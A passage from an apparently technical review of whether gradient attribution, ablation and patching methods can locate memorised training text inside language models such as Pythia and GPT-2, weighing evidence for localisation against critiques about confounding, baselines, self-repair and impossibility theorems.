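But because the prompts differed in their last token, connections that only carry that token's identity could produce the same drop. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt. The experiment shows that recitation is easy to divert by intervening inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that a dedicated trigger exists.

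### Following gradients through training

By the end of training, a memorised sequence has a low loss and a small gradient, so gradients computed during training might reveal more about how the weights came to store it.

Robert Krzyzanowski described an early attempt in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*. It used a model with three layers and 12.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. The experiment recorded how much each training text changed every weight outside the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), which took 882 gigabytes. For each weight, the texts behind its largest changes were then searched for unusually common words. This linked one neuron in the last layer with "war", among other words, although the neuron had not stood out by its activations. In 232 cases, the model predicted "war" with the neuron intact, with it zeroed,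 or both. Zeroing it changed the prediction in 56% of these cases.

The connection was fairly loose, however. Zeroing the neuron usually made the model predict "war" where it previously had not, so the neuron had mostly been suppressing the word. Zeroing it also affected many words the method had not flagged. For a neuron in the first layer, the method missed nearly all the affected words. In *scaling training process transparency*, the Manifund page for a grant to extend the method, Krzyzanowski later reported an engineering bottleneck in scaling it up.

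Another approach divides each change in the loss during training among the weights. Using it, *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that barely more than half of the weights helped to reduce the loss at any given step. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) showed how to divide each change among the training texts as well. The 2026 study of Pythia applies the *ExPLAIND* method to memorisation.

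Let θ be the weights before a training step and θ′ the weights after it, and let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss on a sequence x. Draw a straight line from θ to θ′ and average the gradient of the loss along it:

Φ = ∫₀¹ ∇ℓ(θ + t(θ′ − θ); x) dt

The change in the loss is then exactly:

ℓ(θ′; x) − ℓ(θ; x) = Φ · (θ′ − θ)

This applies the idea of integrated gradients to weights instead of activations. The path runs from the weights before the step to the weights after it, so nobody has to choose a baseline.

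Pythia's optimiser, AdamW, builds each step by subtracting several pieces from the weights. Each text in the batch contributes one piece. Momentum, which carries over gradients from earlier batches, contributes another, and so does weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero. If u is one of these pieces, its contribution to the loss change is −Φ · u, and the contributions of all the pieces add up to the total. A product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so:

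contribution of u = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

The length ‖Φ‖ is the sensitivity of the sequence to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment between Φ and u. It is positive if the update lowers the loss on x, zero if the loss stays the same, and negative if the loss rises. For example, with a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.01, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.007, and an alignment of 0.18 lowers it by 0.0036. Since Φ · u is a sum over weights, researchers can work out how much each weight or layer contributed to the change in loss.

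The method's arithmetic is reliable. In the 2025 paper by Eichin and colleagues that introduced it, the decomposition reproduced every decision of three small networks when the gradient was averaged over 100 points per step. In a simple pruning test on an image classifier, keeping only the highest-scoring 1–30% of weights gave about the same accuracy as a standard pruning method that retrains the network. But the researchers point out that the framework is not designed to give causal explanations. An exact account of how the loss fell during training doesn't determine the effect of deleting a weight afterwards.

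### Memorised sequences in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues analysed Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, focusing on Pythia-1B. For each model they chose 128 sequences, 32 in each of four groups, and filtered out code and repetitive text. The groups differ in how often a sequence occurs in the training data and whether the finished model recites it. The last column of the table gives self-alignment, the alignment between a sequence's gradient and its own update, for most of the later part of training in Pythia-1B.

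| Group | Occurrences | Recited at the end | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeated, memorised | more than 5 | yes | 0.3–0.4 |
| Rare, memorised | 5 or fewer | yes | about 0.25 |
| Often repeated, control | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 |
| Rare, control | 5 or fewer | no | about 0.18 |

These figures come from simulated updates, because replaying the real training would have taken too much compute. At each of 33 checkpoints, the researchers took about 2 million tokens of training data, inserted the chosen sequences and computed a single training step. The results therefore describe what the model would have learned from a sequence at that point in training, whether or not the sequence actually appeared then.

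They also had to leave out momentum, because the public checkpoints don't include the optimiser's internal state. This omission is substantial because, in Pythia's training, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the averaged gradient behind each step, and earlier batches supply the rest.

Self-alignment is far below 1, even though a sequence's update comes from its own gradient, mainly because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This division turns the update away from the direction that would lower the loss fastest. The update turns away less for memorised sequences, so an update of a given size lowers their loss more.

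Self-alignment was higher for memorised sequences from the start of training. The losses separated later, after about 256 steps for often repeated sequences and 1,000 for rare ones. This order suggests that high self-alignment helps cause memorisation. But the gap in self-alignment widened after step 512, when the model had already begun to learn the often repeated sequences, so part of the gap may be a result of memorisation.

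Eichin and colleagues also measured how updates from other training text affected the sequences. From about step 256, these updates tended to raise the loss on memorised sequences that were repeated often, but had little effect on the other groups. The researchers conclude that some sequences need repetition because the model keeps overwriting them, while rare ones survive because other updates mostly do not affect them. However, selection could also produce the small effect on rare memorised sequences. If other updates had overwritten a rare sequence, the final model would not recite it, so it would not be in the memorised group.

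Learning and overwriting were both strongest in the lower layers, and the feed-forward blocks contributed most to self-alignment. This fits the pattern in GPT-Neo. However, other researchers have reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025) points out this discrepancy.

### Predicting memorisation early

If these measurements capture something about memorisation, they should help to predict it. Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorised sequences from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time, and tested it on held-out sequences. The table gives its accuracy at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training.

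| Measurements used | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Loss, sensitivity, update size and alignments | 90.6% | 88.3% |

For Pythia-1B, the extra measurements without the loss gave 75.0%. The combined classifier reached its best result, 96.1%, at step 40,000.

The improvement is 8 sequences out of 128 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The classifier was also partly detecting existing memorisation rather than forecasting it, since by step 10,000 Pythia-1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences correctly.

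The classifier's weights show that self-alignment was the strongest sign of memorisation when the loss was excluded. Once the classifier also had the loss, self-alignment and update size added very little. Most of the improvement came from sensitivity and from alignment with both other text and weight decay, which have more to do with forgetting. Self-alignment may still explain why a sequence's loss falls, but it adds little to the loss as a predictor of which sequences the model will memorise.

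### Setting weights to zero

Eichin and colleagues tested localisation mainly by ablation. For each weight, they added up its contribution to lowering the loss on the 64 memorised sequences. They then set the weights with the largest contributions to zero.

This didn't work at first, because the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the input embeddings, and zeroing them damaged predictions on the control sequences as fast as it stopped recitation. The scores favoured the embeddings because a weight's score depends partly on the size of its update, and the embeddings had the largest updates, probably because AdamW divides by recent gradients. A token's vector receives a gradient from the input only when the token occurs, so a rare token's recent gradients are close to zero, and dividing by them produces a large update.

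A sequence can produce a large update to some weights even if reciting it depends on them no more than processing other text does, and the ablation indicated that this was the case here. Eichin and colleagues therefore regard the high scores as an artefact of training. The model may well need the vector for "email" to recite a passage containing that word, but it needs the same vector to process the word anywhere else.

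The researchers then excluded the embeddings, as Stoehr and colleagues had done from the start. This was sensible, but the problem had not been apparent from the scores, and they discovered it only when the ablation failed.

The method was much more successful among the remaining weights. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the top-scoring 0.02% stopped nearly all recitation, even when the scores came only from the first 2,000 steps of training. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or at most about 20,000 weights, was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of less than about 10%. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

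The two outcomes are not equally sensitive. A single changed token removes a sequence from the count of recited ones, but a few changed tokens barely move the control loss because it is an average. A slight disturbance to the whole model could therefore look like a targeted removal. The researchers also chose one set of weights for all 64 sequences and tested it on the same 64. If zeroing so few weights stops the model from reciting 64 unrelated passages, those weights probably do something that all the passages require, and are unlikely to hold the wording of each.

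Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, so Eichin and colleagues tried removing single heads. Zeroing head 0 in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable. It also raised the control loss by about 0.25, or perplexity by 28%, so the damage extended beyond recitation. They found such heads in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but not in those of 1.4 billion or more. They compare the result to the head that Stoehr and colleagues identified, but that earlier study removed memorised text by adjusting weights throughout the model.

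### What recitation needs and where the text is

An attention head can be necessary for reciting a text without containing any of it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and inserted new sequences for it to memorise. In one version, they froze the attention heads and trained only the feed-forward weights. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, this model memorised 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as a model in which every weight could change. The frozen heads could not have stored any of the new text, but the model still used them when reciting it. When a sequence appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, training the feed-forward weights alone was not enough to memorise it, so the heads may play a larger part when a text is rare.

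Removing heads for reasons unrelated to memorisation can also stop most recitation while the model continues to do well on an ordinary benchmark. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for heads that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. They removed 729 of its 1,200 heads. The model then recited only 473 of the 5,540 sequences it had recited before, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When they used a different benchmark, they selected a different set of 558 heads, and the model recited 1,133 of the sequences after those were removed. Removing random heads also stopped most recitation, but it ruined the model's other predictions. All of these changes are far larger than zeroing a single head.

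Researchers using weight gradients can fairly claim to have found small sets of weights that matter more for recitation than for ordinary prediction, in GPT-Neo 125M and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards. It is harder to show that the weights hold the memorised text. For a particular passage, a researcher would have to remove it from the model and show that the model could still recite the others. Neither study reports such a test.

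## The case that the scores are confounded

Critics of attribution scores argue that a high score does not establish that a component holds a memorised sequence, because other properties of the text or the network can produce the same score. Few of them dispute the arithmetic, since a gradient is an exact derivative and integrated gradients add up to the correct total. Most of the critics' evidence comes from studies of image classifiers, facts and grammar, so applying it to memorised text relies partly on analogy.

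### Where correlation enters

The weights and the text determine everything a transformer computes, so changing one neuron and nothing else has a definite effect on the output. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat a network's sequence of computations as a causal diagram in *The Hydra Effect*. A confounder therefore cannot distort a gradient computed on a single text.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution, classifies all gradient-based methods as measuring association. But it concerns a model's input features, such as a patient's age and weight, which vary together in the world. A researcher can change a neuron on its own, so this criticism is much weaker inside a network.

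Correlation enters when researchers compare memorised sequences with other text, because the two groups differ in more than memorisation.

Another error is to treat the effect of a tiny change to a component as an estimate of the effect of removing it. This can mislead in the same way as a correlation, though it isn't strictly one.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a researcher has 100 memorised passages and 100 control passages. A rare token occurs in 80 of the memorised passages and 20 of the controls. Neuron R fires on exactly the passages with a rare token. Neuron M fires on 40 of the 80 memorised passages with a rare token, and on nothing else.

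| Neuron | Fires on memorised | Fires on controls | Raw difference | Difference among rare-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| M | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The raw difference ranks R above M, although R responds only to rare tokens. R fires on every passage that contains a rare token, memorised or not, so its difference disappears when only those passages are compared. Among the same passages, M fires on half of the memorised ones and none of the controls. M is the better candidate, but the evidence for it is still a correlation. For example, the 40 passages might all be newsletter forms, and M might respond to any newsletter form.

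The next example needs only one text. Two components, a and b, are each enough to produce the output:

y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

A slight change to a makes no difference, because a + b is already well above 1, so the gradient is zero. Setting a to zero makes no difference either, because b alone keeps y at 1. Only removing both reduces y, from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each component 0.5, because the gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 1 halfway along the path, and 0 after that.

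Integrated gradients do better here than the gradient or single ablation, both of which miss the two components entirely. But two other functions with quite different behaviour receive the same scores:

| Output, with a = b = 1 | Gradient for each | Integrated gradients for each | Fall in y if one is removed | Fall in y if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
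| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A component that scores 0.5 could therefore be unnecessary, supply half of the output, or be essential to it.

The product also illustrates a problem with shared components. Let y = g × m, with both at 1, where m responds to a single memorised passage and g serves all text. Integrated gradients give each 0.5, although only m is specific to that passage. Ablation can't distinguish them either, because removing either one takes y to zero. The researcher has to repeat the ablation on another text. If the output for that text is g × c, with c also at 1, removing g takes it to zero too, while removing m doesn't change it.

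### Loss, rarity and repetition

The loss is the most obvious confounder, because its gradients shrink as the model assigns more probability to the correct token. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score is 50 times smaller than at 0.5, regardless of which components produce the prediction.

Attribution scores also depend on which quantity the researcher differentiates. Dai and colleagues use the token's probability p, whose gradient with respect to the token's raw score (logit) is p(1 − p). This gradient is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If the researcher differentiates the raw score instead, the gradient is 1 at every probability. This choice can change whether a component ranks high or low across texts, even when the model stays the same.

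Stoehr and colleagues partly avoided the problem by looking at how the gradient was distributed across layers instead of its total size. This removes differences in scale but not changes in shape, such as those that occur when a prediction is confident and attention is already concentrated on one token.

A researcher could also compare memorised sequences with other texts that have the same loss, but memorisation lowers the loss, so matching on it can hide part of a real difference. The back-door criterion, the standard rule for choosing what to adjust for, excludes anything that the supposed cause affects. Texts that a model predicts almost perfectly without having memorised them are also unusual. Many are lists or templates, so the two groups would differ in predictability.

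Rarity is easier to control for because it is a property of the text and exists before training. Stoehr and colleagues found an attention head that attends to rare tokens in any text, and Eichin and colleagues found inflated scores for token embeddings. Both findings resemble neuron R. But if the model uses rare tokens to look up a passage, as Stoehr and colleagues suggest, matching on rarity could hide components the model needs for recitation.

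Repetition also affects which texts are in the memorised group. Much repeated text is boilerplate, so a neuron that responds to the style of web forms will be more active on memorised sequences than on ordinary prose. Eichin and colleagues partly address the effect of repetition with their control groups. Sequences that occurred more than five times but were not memorised had about the same self-alignment as rare controls, so repetition alone doesn't explain the higher values for memorised sequences. But "more than five" covers a wide range, and the memorised sequences could still have been repeated far more often than the controls.

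### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues make the most direct challenge to knowledge neurons. They ran Dai and colleagues' search on grammar instead of facts. They reasoned that if the method finds stores of factual knowledge, it shouldn't work equally well for the difference between "this" and "these".

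Niu and colleagues' main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". To select neurons in BERT, they again started by requiring a neuron to score highly in 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remained.

So the small number of neurons again results from the search. The final threshold is more informative because it shows how consistently the same neurons recur. The average threshold was 62% to 78% for the grammar tests that Niu and colleagues report, and 52% to 81% for the kinds of fact. They also compared the full pattern of scores across prompts, which needs no threshold, and again found grammar and facts in the same range. Both sets of neurons were in the top layers.

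The search found the same grammar neurons for most noun pairs. One neuron appeared in the results for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and another appeared for every pair with "these" or "those". Zeroing this plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search.

It also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes before a plural noun, but it isn't grammatically plural, since English allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks how often words occur together, and that feed-forward neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

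Changing the neurons seldom changed the model's choice. Accuracy on the grammar tests fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. The grammar test is demanding because, when a model strongly prefers the right word, that word's probability can fall a lot before the model's choice changes. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

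The search also finds neurons for grammar and can't distinguish them from neurons for facts, so passing it is weak evidence that a neuron holds a particular fact, though facts may still have neurons. The objection about word co-occurrence needs some adjustment for memorised sequences, which Niu and colleagues did not study. A model has to store the order of the words to recite a text, so a neuron that promotes one word after another could be part of the store. But a common pairing such as "scattered" with a plural noun helps with thousands of texts, and a neuron for it would score highly on any memorised passage that contained that pairing.

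### Scores that hardly depend on training

A score that locates learned content should change when the learning is undone. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They studied scores for pixels, which are usually displayed as an image called a saliency map. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

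When every weight in the network was random, the maps from plain gradients changed, but those from a popular variant called Guided Backpropagation looked the same. This variant discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but only if the signs of the scores were included. It stayed high when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several stages of randomisation. This is because integrated gradients multiply the input by an average gradient. If the input is bright in some places and black in others, the product keeps that pattern whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed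 this by multiplying an image by random numbers, which still left a recognisable picture.

Scores for neurons and weights are both built from products of an activation and a gradient. A neuron's score is its gradient times its activation, and at each token the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it times the gradient of the unit it feeds. Unusually large activations could therefore dominate a ranking that ignores signs, even if training gave them no role in the output. Adebayo and colleagues tested only pixels, so this is an inference from the formula.

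A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so they must have memorised the labels. Their integrated-gradient maps still showed the digit in the image clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for maps from a network trained on the correct labels.

Two later studies defend gradient scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights. For integrated gradients, the correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. This agrees with what Adebayo and colleagues found for signed scores, so the dispute is mostly about unsigned scores.

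Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test is confounded. The images in the original experiments mostly show one centred object. An untrained network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, and the object is also the correct answer for the trained network, so two similar maps could both be right. The confounder is the choice of task, which affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

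To separate these effects, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the relevant part of the image was not the obvious one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to an image of a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one. Its maps for the two networks differed, each highlighting the correct object, and both differed from the map of an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried passed once they controlled the task.

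For memorised text, the closest equivalent is to compute the same scores in a model that never saw the passage. Shaaban and Elmahallawy did something similar by comparing a model trained on real names with one trained on masked names. If a neuron scores equally highly in both models, its score can't be evidence that the neuron stores the name.

### A theorem about complete scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of scores can fail to answer simple questions about a model. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user decides from the score alone. Call the probability of recognising the first behaviour the sensitivity and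 that of recognising the second the specificity, each measured on the model where the user does worst. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The score is complete, so the features' scores add up to the correct total.
- The score is linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
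- The baseline lies outside the small range of values that the question is about.
- The possible models include those that behave in any given way within that range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

A neuron can have the same score in two models even when a small increase in its activation has opposite effects on their outputs. Suppose that as the activation goes from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs from 0 to 1.2 at an activation of 0.8 and then falls back to 1. Completeness forces the score to be 1 in both models because both outputs start at 0 and end at 1. But at full activation, a small increase raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The plain gradient gives the correct direction in both cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always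 will if the change is small enough.

The theorem concerns the worst model, so the scores might be more reliable on ordinary ones. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a very simple family of curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, and showed that for suitable baselines the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to a feature at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

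The theorem has limited bearing on localisation because it concerns small changes near the current value, whereas someone looking for a memorised sequence usually wants to know what happens if a neuron is removed. Removing a neuron moves it to the baseline, and completeness fixes the total effect of that move. But completeness doesn't determine how the total divides among components that the researcher moved together, and the three functions with identical scores show how wrong the resulting division can be. The theorem also covers only complete and linear methods, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

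*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another theorem, that no ranking of features that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If one model relies on feature a and another on feature b, a stable ranking, meaning one that stays the same across models, must be wrong about one of them. Leaving the pair unranked avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete. Stability across models may not matter to someone searching one finished model, but it matters a good deal for a general claim, such as that language models store memorised text in their lower layers.

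### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients measure a difference from a baseline, so the choice of baseline partly determines which components receive credit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every text. It gets full credit for whatever it adds to the output if the baseline is zero, but none if the baseline is its average activation, because its activation never differs from that average. Dai and colleagues used zero, which favours components that are active on all text. Using the average would hide a component that the model needs for everything, including the memorised passage.

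Neither answer is wrong, because the two baselines correspond to different questions. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution, including the baseline, the path and what counts as the absence of a feature, and recommend that researchers report all five. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences in the question rather than from errors.

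### Redundancy and self-repair

In the min(1, a + b) example, b is already active when the researcher removes a. Language models can also compensate by changing what later components do. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts that the model completed correctly. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the raw score of the top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score, excluding any effect through later layers. The total effect is how much the score changes when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets the rest of the model respond.

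For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers also partly offset the loss, because they normally suppress the top answer and suppressed it less when attention contributed less to it.

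Suppose a layer adds 3 to the correct token's score. When a researcher removes the layer, a later attention layer adds an extra 1.5 and the feed-forward layers subtract 1 less than usual, so the score falls by only 0.5. The ablation would suggest that the layer hardly matters, although it supplied most of the answer in the intact model.

The model had not been trained to cope with missing parts. Its training did not use dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so teaches some networks to do this.

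*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour in single attention heads. The study replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. Later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, usually leaving a small effect. Eichin and colleagues removed heads from the same model and found that a head in the first layer mattered most for recitation. Self-repair might have made later heads look less important than they are.

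Self-repair can bias a search in either direction. A gradient covers every path to the output, so it includes some of the compensation by other components and can underrate a component the model normally relies on. A score based on direct effects excludes that compensation and can overrate a component the model could easily replace.

### False negatives in attribution patching

Many recent searches use gradients openly as a shortcut for interventions. Activation patching between two prompts needs a separate run for each component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

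estimate = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient on this prompt

Lasy and colleagues' circuits for memorised Wikipedia passages rest on an estimate of this kind, with integrated gradients in place of the single gradient.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared these estimates with real patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two situations in which the estimate misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and scores the first 5 points higher, which gives it 99.3% of the attention. Patching changes the difference to −5 points, and the first token's share drops to 0.7%, a change of −0.987. But at the starting point, the share changes by only 0.0066 per point, so the estimate is −10 × 0.0066, or −0.066, about a fifteenth of the true change.

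This could be a particular problem for memorised text if recitation depends on heads that attend very strongly to a few distinctive tokens. Kramár and colleagues did not test memorised passages, so how often it happens in such text is unknown.

The estimate also fails when a component has a positive effect along one path and a negative effect along another. If the direct effect is 1 and the effect through later layers is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking. Self-repair produces this kind of cancellation. Two of the three worst misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

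They propose a fix for each problem. For attention, they recalculate the attention weights exactly after the change and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the size of the resulting estimates, so the two paths no longer always cancel. The second fix takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

Kramár and colleagues view gradients favourably overall. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and their fixes improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on an arbitrary pair of passages from the Pile. They recommend using it as a first filter, then actually patching the top-ranked components. This second step identifies components that the estimate ranked too high, but not those it ranked too low to be checked. They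 therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

Even a perfect estimate would share patching's own blind spot for components with an active backup.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Two recent studies compared attribution scores with interventions on every component of a network, or nearly so. Neither studied memorisation.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers and help to train it. A reward model outputs a single number, and Nadaf scored each component by how much its output adds directly to that number. Nadaf then compared these scores with the effects of patching for 64 attention and feed-forward blocks. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.027 for a model called ArmoRM and −0.256 for one called Skywork, where 1 would mean that both measures put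 the blocks in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated.

In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward block had the highest attribution score, while the first had by far the largest patching effect. This is roughly what one would expect when comparing direct with total effects. The last block adds its output directly to the result. Every later layer depends on the first block, so swapping the first block's output between two answers changes nearly everything downstream. The first block therefore resembles g in the product example, and its large patching effect doesn't mean the model stores a preference there.

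The result is also narrow. Nadaf used one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so each average covers only three examples. The score contains no gradient through the later layers, so the result is weak evidence about gradient methods in particular. It does show that an exact breakdown of an output can be useless for predicting the effect of changing a part.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used a network whose wiring copies a fruit fly's motion-vision system. The network has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could intervene on every one and compare the true effects with the scores. In the main test, he replaced each connection's signal with its average over other films. He then tried some scores designed to estimate the effect of that replacement and others designed to estimate the effect of setting the connection to zero.

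| Score | Removal it was designed for | Rank correlation with true effects | Share of the true top 20 in its own top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | Setting to zero | 0.126 | 48.5% |
| Single gradient | Average signal | 0.872 | 65.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Setting to zero | 0.065 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | Average signal | 0.475 | 50.5% |

The figures are averages over ten versions of the network and two behaviours. Matching the score to the intervention made a very large difference to the full ranking but a smaller one at the top. Even with the mismatch, the single gradient ranked a truly important connection above an unimportant one 93.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% when matched. The mismatched score would therefore have worked fairly well for making a shortlist, but it would have badly misled a researcher who wanted to know how much each connection mattered.

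Integrated gradients did worse than the single gradient, probably because their path scales all 604 connections together, while the test changed one at a time. Averaging over a path helps with saturation, but it can also include interactions that were not part of the test.

Dhawan then tested whether the top-ranked connections could produce the behaviour by themselves. He set all the others to zero and counted how many top-ranked connections he had to keep for the network to handle at least six of eight test films normally. When he ranked connections by their true individual effects, he had to keep a median of 320 out of 604. Even exact measurements of what each connection does alone were therefore a poor guide to how the connections work together.

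### Matching the controls, the baseline and the intervention

Defenders of attribution can answer much of this criticism by designing the comparison better. For neurons R and M, this means comparing passages that are alike in rarity. Taking the difference separately for passages with and without a rare token, then averaging over the two equal groups, gives 0 for R and 0.25 for M. Researchers can do the same for length, topic and number of repetitions, but each new property divides the passages into smaller groups. With 64 memorised sequences, as in Eichin and colleagues' study, five properties with two levels each would leave an average of two sequences per group.

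A better baseline corrects the scores for the product g × m. If the researcher sets g's baseline to 1, its usual value on other text, and keeps m's at zero, integrated gradients assign 0 to g and 1 to m. But the averages used as baselines have to come from other text. When Dhawan replaced connections with their average signal on the same film, tiny sets of connections appeared to be enough to produce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those sets contained any route from the network's light receptors to its output, so the averages themselves were supplying information about the film. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over the memorised passage could likewise supply information about the passage.

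When either of two components can produce the output alone, as in min(1, a + b), no choice of control or baseline will reveal them. The researcher has to remove both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. Patching random groups or learning a mask over all the components at once makes the search more manageable.

The cleanest controls for memorisation would come from randomising which passages appear in the training data. Wei and colleagues randomly chose which passages appeared 256 times in their models' training data and which never appeared, so the two groups should be alike on average in their rare tokens, predictability and style. The groups would still differ in loss, so a researcher who compared them to find high-scoring components would need to ablate those components and test both groups before concluding that the components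 matter specifically for recitation.

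## The case that memorised content has no single place

Attribution methods rank the parts of a model, so they always produce a top-scoring set, even when no small set of parts holds the memorised text. Some researchers think ordinarily trained models usually have no such small set, and that this is why the scores conflict. Lemley and Cooper make the weaker claim that researchers typically can't identify where a model stores memorised training data.

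The view combines three claims that need different evidence. A memorised sequence may be spread over many components, each supplying a little. The model may hold several copies, so that no single copy is necessary. The components that matter may also change with the prompt. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, if two neurons each held a complete copy, neither copy would be necessary, but the content would not be spread over many components.

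### Spread over many components

Classifiers allow a direct test, because a network can learn random wrong labels only by memorising them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave such labels to 10% of the images in three standard datasets. At the time, many researchers believed that a network's early layers learn general features and its last layers memorise.

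They first measured the gradients in each layer during training. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradients as all the correctly labelled ones together, although there were only a ninth as many of them. The pattern was similar in every layer.

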